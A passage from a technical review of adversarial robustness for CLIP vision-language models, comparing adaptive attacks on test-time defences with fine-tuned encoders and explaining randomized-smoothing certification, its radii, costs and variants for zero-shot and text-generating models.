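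ATAC retains 7.7% accuracy, which is clearly better than TTC's 1.1% and which Su and Balogh call nontrivial. But this is an upper estimate from the defence's own designers, and it could fall a long way if someone else improves the attack, as ADP's did. Counting an image as robust only if it withstands both Avoid and Lure could also lower the figure.

### Encoders with the defence in their weights

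An adversarially trained encoder has no test-time step to get around, so ordinary PGD with access to its weights is already an informed attack. Adaptive attacks on ATAC and TTC therefore make for a fairer comparison with such encoders than the usual attacks, which ignore the test-time defence.

Su and Balogh list results for three fine-tuned encoders on the six datasets they used for their adaptive attacks. The encoder results are for ten-step PGD at 4/255, while the TTC and ATAC results are for Lure. All the models use CLIP ViT-B/32, and the table gives averages in per cent.

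| System | Clean | Attacked by someone who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 60.3 | 0.0 |
| TTC | 54.7 | 1.1 |
| ATAC | 57.3 | 7.7 |
| FARE | 43.8 | 3.3 |
| TeCoA | 32.5 | 6.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 34.1 | 7.6 |

ATAC has lost its lead of more than 70 points over the fine-tuned encoders and is now about as robust as PMG-AFT. It still has a large advantage on clean images, so it remains the best choice among these six.

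These are weak examples of fine-tuned encoders, however, because they were trained on TinyImageNet, probably with attacks of only two steps. Nguyen and colleagues' FARE and TeCoA encoders of the same size, trained on ImageNet with ten-step attacks, kept about 23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, though on a different set of datasets. If the difference in datasets explains only part of that gap, a well-trained encoder is considerably more robust than ATAC against an informed attacker, but it loses 10 to 20 points of clean accuracy.

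A defence trained into the weights can also make weak attacks fail without making the model robust. The model underneath ATLD+, which had no test-time step, kept 65.4% accuracy under 100 steps of an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss, but 7.7% under APGD with cross-entropy and targeted DLR losses. Among CLIP encoders, TGA-ZSR's collapse under AutoAttack in one study looks like the same problem. Evaluators still need strong attacks with several losses and restarts to test trained encoders, but they can use standard ones.

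Xing and colleagues gained about 14 points of robust accuracy at 1/255 by adding TTC to FARE, but they tested the combination against an attacker who didn't know about TTC. Hedge Defense, which they call the method closest to theirs, also improved an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues when the attacker ignored the defence, raising robust accuracy from 59.2% to 65.5%. Accuracy fell back to 59.2% when Croce and colleagues took the worse of that attack and one computed through the defence. TTC's gain on FARE is larger and might partly survive, but showing this would require an attack on both together.

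## Can a prediction be guaranteed within a perturbation budget?

When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. A certificate rules this out by proving that no perturbation within a certain distance, called the certified radius, changes the prediction, however much the attacker knows about the defence.

Proofs that follow every possible perturbation through a network's layers become infeasible as networks grow. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that no exact method at the time could handle networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. The paper's method doesn't look inside the network, so it also works for large ones.

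### A vote among noisy copies

In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), classifies each copy and takes the majority class. If $F$ is the ordinary classifier, the smoothed one is

$$G(x)=\arg\max_c\,P\big(F(x+n)=c\big),\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

A small perturbation can completely change $F$'s answer for one image, but it only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so most votes stay the same. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that $G$'s answer is the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

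$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)=2.33$. In practice, the defender assumes that all the other votes go to one class, so $p_B=1-p_A$ and the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The proof looks for the classifier that would lose votes fastest. Suppose a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies are "cat", and the attacker moves the centre of the cloud by δ. The worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, because the whole shift then carries copies towards it. In that direction, the boundary is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the centre, so the share of "cat" votes after the shift is

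$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise and returns the most common class. If that class has a share $p_A$ of the copies and the noise has standard deviation σ, its share stays above one half under any perturbation δ with $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.99, this radius is 1.16. A perturbation of norm 0.5 could lower the share from 99% to 91% at worst, and one of norm 1 could lower it to 63%. A classifier with a flat decision boundary can reach this worst case, so nobody can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ alone.

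The attacker's method and knowledge don't appear in the formula. Adaptive attacks like those that broke TTC can't change the answer within the radius.

### Sampling error and abstention

The defender can only estimate $p_A$. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the majority class and another 100,000 copies to count how often the classifier predicts that class. From this count, they compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% probability, which they use in the formula. If the bound is 0.5 or lower, the procedure abstains. Each certificate therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample.

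The number of copies also limits the radius. If all $m$ copies get the same class, the lower bound is $0.001^{1/m}$. With σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

When only 90% of an image's copies agree, the radius is about 0.56 with 1,000 copies and 0.63 with 100,000. The extra computation matters mainly for images on which almost all copies agree.

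A defender who only wants the smoothed answer, without a radius, can use fewer copies and abstain when no class is clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention more frequent, because a perturbation just inside the radius can leave the right class with barely more than half the votes. The service then gives no answer even though the true majority hasn't changed, which could be enough for the attacker if a filter lets undecided images through.

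### From an L2 radius to a change in every pixel

An L∞ attacker can change all 150,528 colour values by up to ε at once, so a certificate that covers every such change needs an L2 radius of at least $\epsilon\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388ε. For ε = 1/255, that is about 1.52.

The radius of 1.16 from the example covers a change of only about 0.76/255 per colour value when every value changes. The prediction is therefore not guaranteed against an attacker who changes every value by one brightness step (1/255), even though 99% of the noisy copies agree. The certificate would cover a one-step change to any 88,000 of the values, or a change from dark to full brightness in any one value.

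Stronger noise makes a radius of 1.52 easier to reach, provided the classifier still recognises the image.

| Noise σ | Share of copies that must agree |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.99999994% |
| 0.5 | 99.88% |
| 1.0 | 93.6% |

With σ = 0.25, the defender would need about 12 billion copies, all given the same label, to prove such a high share. A budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.09, so the defender would need that many copies even with σ = 1. At that setting, the standard deviation of the noise equals the full range of pixel brightness.

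Different noise doesn't seem to solve the problem. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) note in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* that certificates for norms other than L2 shrink with the square root of the number of colour values and are too small to be useful. Small images are easier to protect. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 radius of 0.22 is enough to cover a change of up to 1/255 in every value, but only if the attacker and the defender both work on the image before CLIP's preprocessing enlarges it.

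### Stable answers can be wrong

Smoothing never uses the true class, so a defender without labels can certify any image. But wrong predictions can be certified too. If CLIP classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a cat picture as "dog", the prediction "dog" gets a certified radius of 1.16.

A certificate is useful even if someone may already have altered the image. Suppose the received image has a certified radius of 1.16 and the attacker's perturbation had a norm of 1. The original image is then within that radius, so the defender can conclude without seeing it that the smoothed classifier would have given it the same answer. A small radius is ambiguous, however, because the image may already have been close to a decision boundary or an attacker may have moved it there.

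Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right and certifies to at least $r$. Without labels, the defender can measure only the share of images certified to that radius, whether or not the predicted class is correct. This share is a poor guide for choosing the noise level σ, because noise strong enough to make CLIP assign every image the same class would also give every image a large radius. If clean accuracy is known, subtracting the share of images without a certificate at $r$ gives a lower bound on certified accuracy, which an attack on unlabelled images can't provide.

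### Reusing certificates when the prompts change

CLIP's prompts are part of the classifier, so new prompts require new certificates. Nirala and colleagues needed 67 seconds to classify 100,000 noisy copies of each image with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Their framework, Open Vocabulary Certification (OVC), saves time by reusing earlier computations for the same image.

One version reuses the certificate. For each image, the defender stores the votes under several known prompt wordings, along with the random seeds that produced the noise. When a new wording arrives, the defender classifies 10,000 of the same noisy copies and finds the known wording whose answers agree best. If the two differ on less than 1% of the copies, the defender computes an upper bound ζ on the true disagreement and certifies

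$$R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A-\zeta)$$

With $p_A$ = 0.99, ζ = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the radius falls from 1.16 to 1.03. If no known wording is close enough, the defender starts again with all 100,000 copies.

Nirala and colleagues treated 70 of OpenAI's 80 ImageNet wordings as known and the other ten as new, and found that reusing certificates from the known wordings saved little time. Similar text embeddings didn't guarantee similar certificates, since $p_A$ varied widely even between wordings with a cosine similarity above 0.98. At σ = 0.25, only about 30% of images had a known wording that agreed closely enough, and certification was 1.3 times as fast as starting from scratch. At σ = 1, it was slightly slower.

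Storing the embeddings of the noisy copies works much better. The image encoder doesn't use the prompts, so the defender can compare the stored embeddings with any new class names. This cut the time from 67 to 1.44 seconds and gave exactly the same radii, but took 205 MB of storage per image. A third version stores only the mean and covariance of the embeddings, which needs 8.4 MB and is about 137 times as fast as standard smoothing. It assumes that the embeddings follow a normal distribution, so it no longer gives a proof, and some of its radii were too large. Lowering $p_A$ by 1% corrected this in the experiments, but isn't guaranteed to do so for other images.

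All three versions save time only when the same image is classified again with new prompts, so they suit an archive that users sort repeatedly but not a service that classifies each new image once.

OVC also leaves accuracy unchanged. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, CLIP's certified accuracy fell considerably as the noise increased, which Nirala and colleagues attribute to its training on clean images. They measure their radii after CLIP's preprocessing, which divides the colour values by about 0.27, so the radii look larger than they are. A radius of 1 after preprocessing is about 0.27 on the original scale, which covers a change of only 0.18/255 in every value. They describe CLIP's certified robustness on the original scale as "quite limited".

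### Removing the noise first

Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy labelled images. A defender without labelled task data can instead place a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The proof makes no assumptions about $F$, so it also holds when $F$ is a denoiser followed by a classifier.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a published diffusion model with BEiT, a classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet. They removed the noise in a single step. The usual gradual process made the classifier less accurate, probably because the diffusion model filled in details that weren't in the original image. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy in brackets.

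| L2 radius | Covers every change up to | Trained on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | Denoiser and BEiT (Carlini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 49 (67) | 71.1 (82.8) |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 37 (57) | 54.3 (77.1) |
| 1.5 | 0.99/255 | 29 (57) | 38.1 (77.1) |
| 2.0 | 1.31/255 | 19 (57) | 29.5 (60.0) |
| 3.0 | 1.97/255 | 12 (44) | 13.1 (60.0) |

Larger radii need stronger noise, so clean accuracy decreases down the table. With the denoiser, guaranteeing 38.1% accuracy against nearly every change of 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 11.5 points.

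These results don't carry over directly to zero-shot classification. BEiT learned ImageNet's classes from labels, whereas zero-shot CLIP would start with lower clean accuracy. The diffusion model didn't need class labels, but it learned from ImageNet photographs and may remove the wrong details from satellite images or medical scans. Even denoised ImageNet photographs differ from the images the classifier learned from. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports significantly better certified results after making the classifier robust to this difference.

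In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), averaging votes over five denoised versions of each noisy copy, instead of using one, raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Extra votes strengthen the right answer on easy images but can strengthen a wrong one on hard images.

The defender can also adapt the prompt to noisy images. According to the review *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), PromptSmooth learns text prompts that keep medical vision-language models accurate under different levels of Gaussian noise, with much less computation.

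### Certifying the embedding

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the embeddings of noisy copies instead of counting votes. Let $\bar c$ be the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the noisy copies and that of the clean image, and let $S=(1+\bar c)/2$. If a perturbation has an L2 norm of at most ε, the averaged embedding of the attacked image has a cosine similarity to the clean image's embedding of at least

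$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

As with FARE's limit on embedding error, the prompts don't appear in this bound, so it holds for any class names. To guarantee the answer as well, the bound must be above a threshold for every competing class. If the predicted class leads a competitor by $m$ and the two prompts have cosine similarity ρ, the threshold is

$$\gamma=\sqrt{1-\frac{m^2}{2(1-\rho)}}$$

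For a lead of 0.03 and ρ = 0.8, γ is 0.9989. The defender could certify a radius only if the embeddings of the noisy copies had an average similarity of more than 0.9989 to the clean one. Voting is less demanding because the noisy embeddings can move far from the clean one, as long as most stay on the correct side of the decision boundary.

Xia and colleagues added a small denoiser before the encoder and a correction network after it, which they trained without labels on 5,000 ImageNet images. In their zero-shot test, the model had to choose the right caption for a COCO photograph from all the captions in the test set. The table gives accuracy in per cent with σ = 0.25.

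| Encoder | Without smoothing | Certified at radius 0 | At 0.125 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 56.1 | 45.2 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | 67.7 | 60.1 | 27.3 | 20.6 | 16.0 |

For a 224×224 image, a radius of 0.25 covers a change of only 0.16/255 in every pixel value. Classification with a few distinct classes may be easier to certify than matching images to COCO captions, since many of those captions are nearly interchangeable and the best and second-best matches score almost the same.

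The results at a radius of 0.5 may be too high. With the same noise and CLIP encoder, no ImageNet image had a guaranteed similarity above 0.5 at that radius. Certifying a caption requires a similarity close to 1, yet 9.3% of the COCO photographs passed certification. The difference in images seems unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

With CLIP and σ = 0.5, certified accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes was much higher, at 72.6% for a radius of 0.5 and 50.0% for a radius of 1.0. Without the denoiser and correction network, it was 37.0% and 6.6%. Xia and colleagues trained the class vectors on labelled images, so this wasn't a zero-shot test. That training also widened the gaps between classes. Ordinary voting did about as well, at 73.3% and 53.0%.

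### When the model writes text

A model that answers in sentences may word its answer differently for every noisy copy, so there may be no majority. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to sort the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, robot commands, or groups of answers with the same meaning. The certificate then covers the class of the answer, not its wording. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) similarly certifies the answer extracted from the model's response to a medical question.

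The sorting model can make mistakes. If it assigns a share $q$ of the answers to the majority class and is wrong at rate $e$, Seferis and colleagues estimate the true share as

$$p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

This assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Suppose the sorting model labels 10% of harmful answers as harmless but never makes the opposite mistake. If 45% of the answers are really harmless, it will label 50.5% of them harmless, a false majority.

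### Computing cost and the gap to tested budgets

Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies took Nirala and colleagues 35 seconds with CLIP ViT-B/32 and 147 seconds with ViT-B/16 on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. A large diffusion model adds much more time. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image for denoising and classification in batches of 32. Their 10,000 copies would take about four hours if that is the time for each noisy copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a whole batch.

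Empirical tests of CLIP defences usually start at 1/255, about six times the budget covered by a radius of 0.25 in the COCO experiment. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, a FARE encoder with ViT-L/14 kept 74.6% accuracy on datasets of general objects under ten-step PGD at 1/255. Carlini and colleagues could guarantee only 38.1% accuracy at almost the same budget, even with a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. The two results come from different datasets. They also measure different things, because a better attack within the budget could lower FARE's accuracy but not the certified figure, apart from sampling error.

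A smoothed classifier may also be more robust than its certificate guarantees. The L2 radius has to cover perturbations concentrated in a few pixels, which an L∞ attacker can't make, and the proof assumes the worst possible decision boundary. Attacks can test how much robustness is uncertified only if they target the classification itself. On the 50 ImageNet classes, Xia and colleagues measured 86.2% accuracy for smoothed CLIP under APGD with an L2 budget of 16, enough to change every value by more than 10/255. But their attack tried to move the embedding away from its original position. Only 0.6% of embeddings kept a similarity above 0.5 in the corresponding test, so an attack that pushed them towards a wrong class might have lowered accuracy much further.

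A service could reserve full certification for the images that matter most and use only 100 noisy copies for each of the rest. Classifying an ImageNet image with 100 copies took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds. With noise of σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote of 100 copies would guarantee the answer only against changes of up to 0.49/255 in every pixel value.
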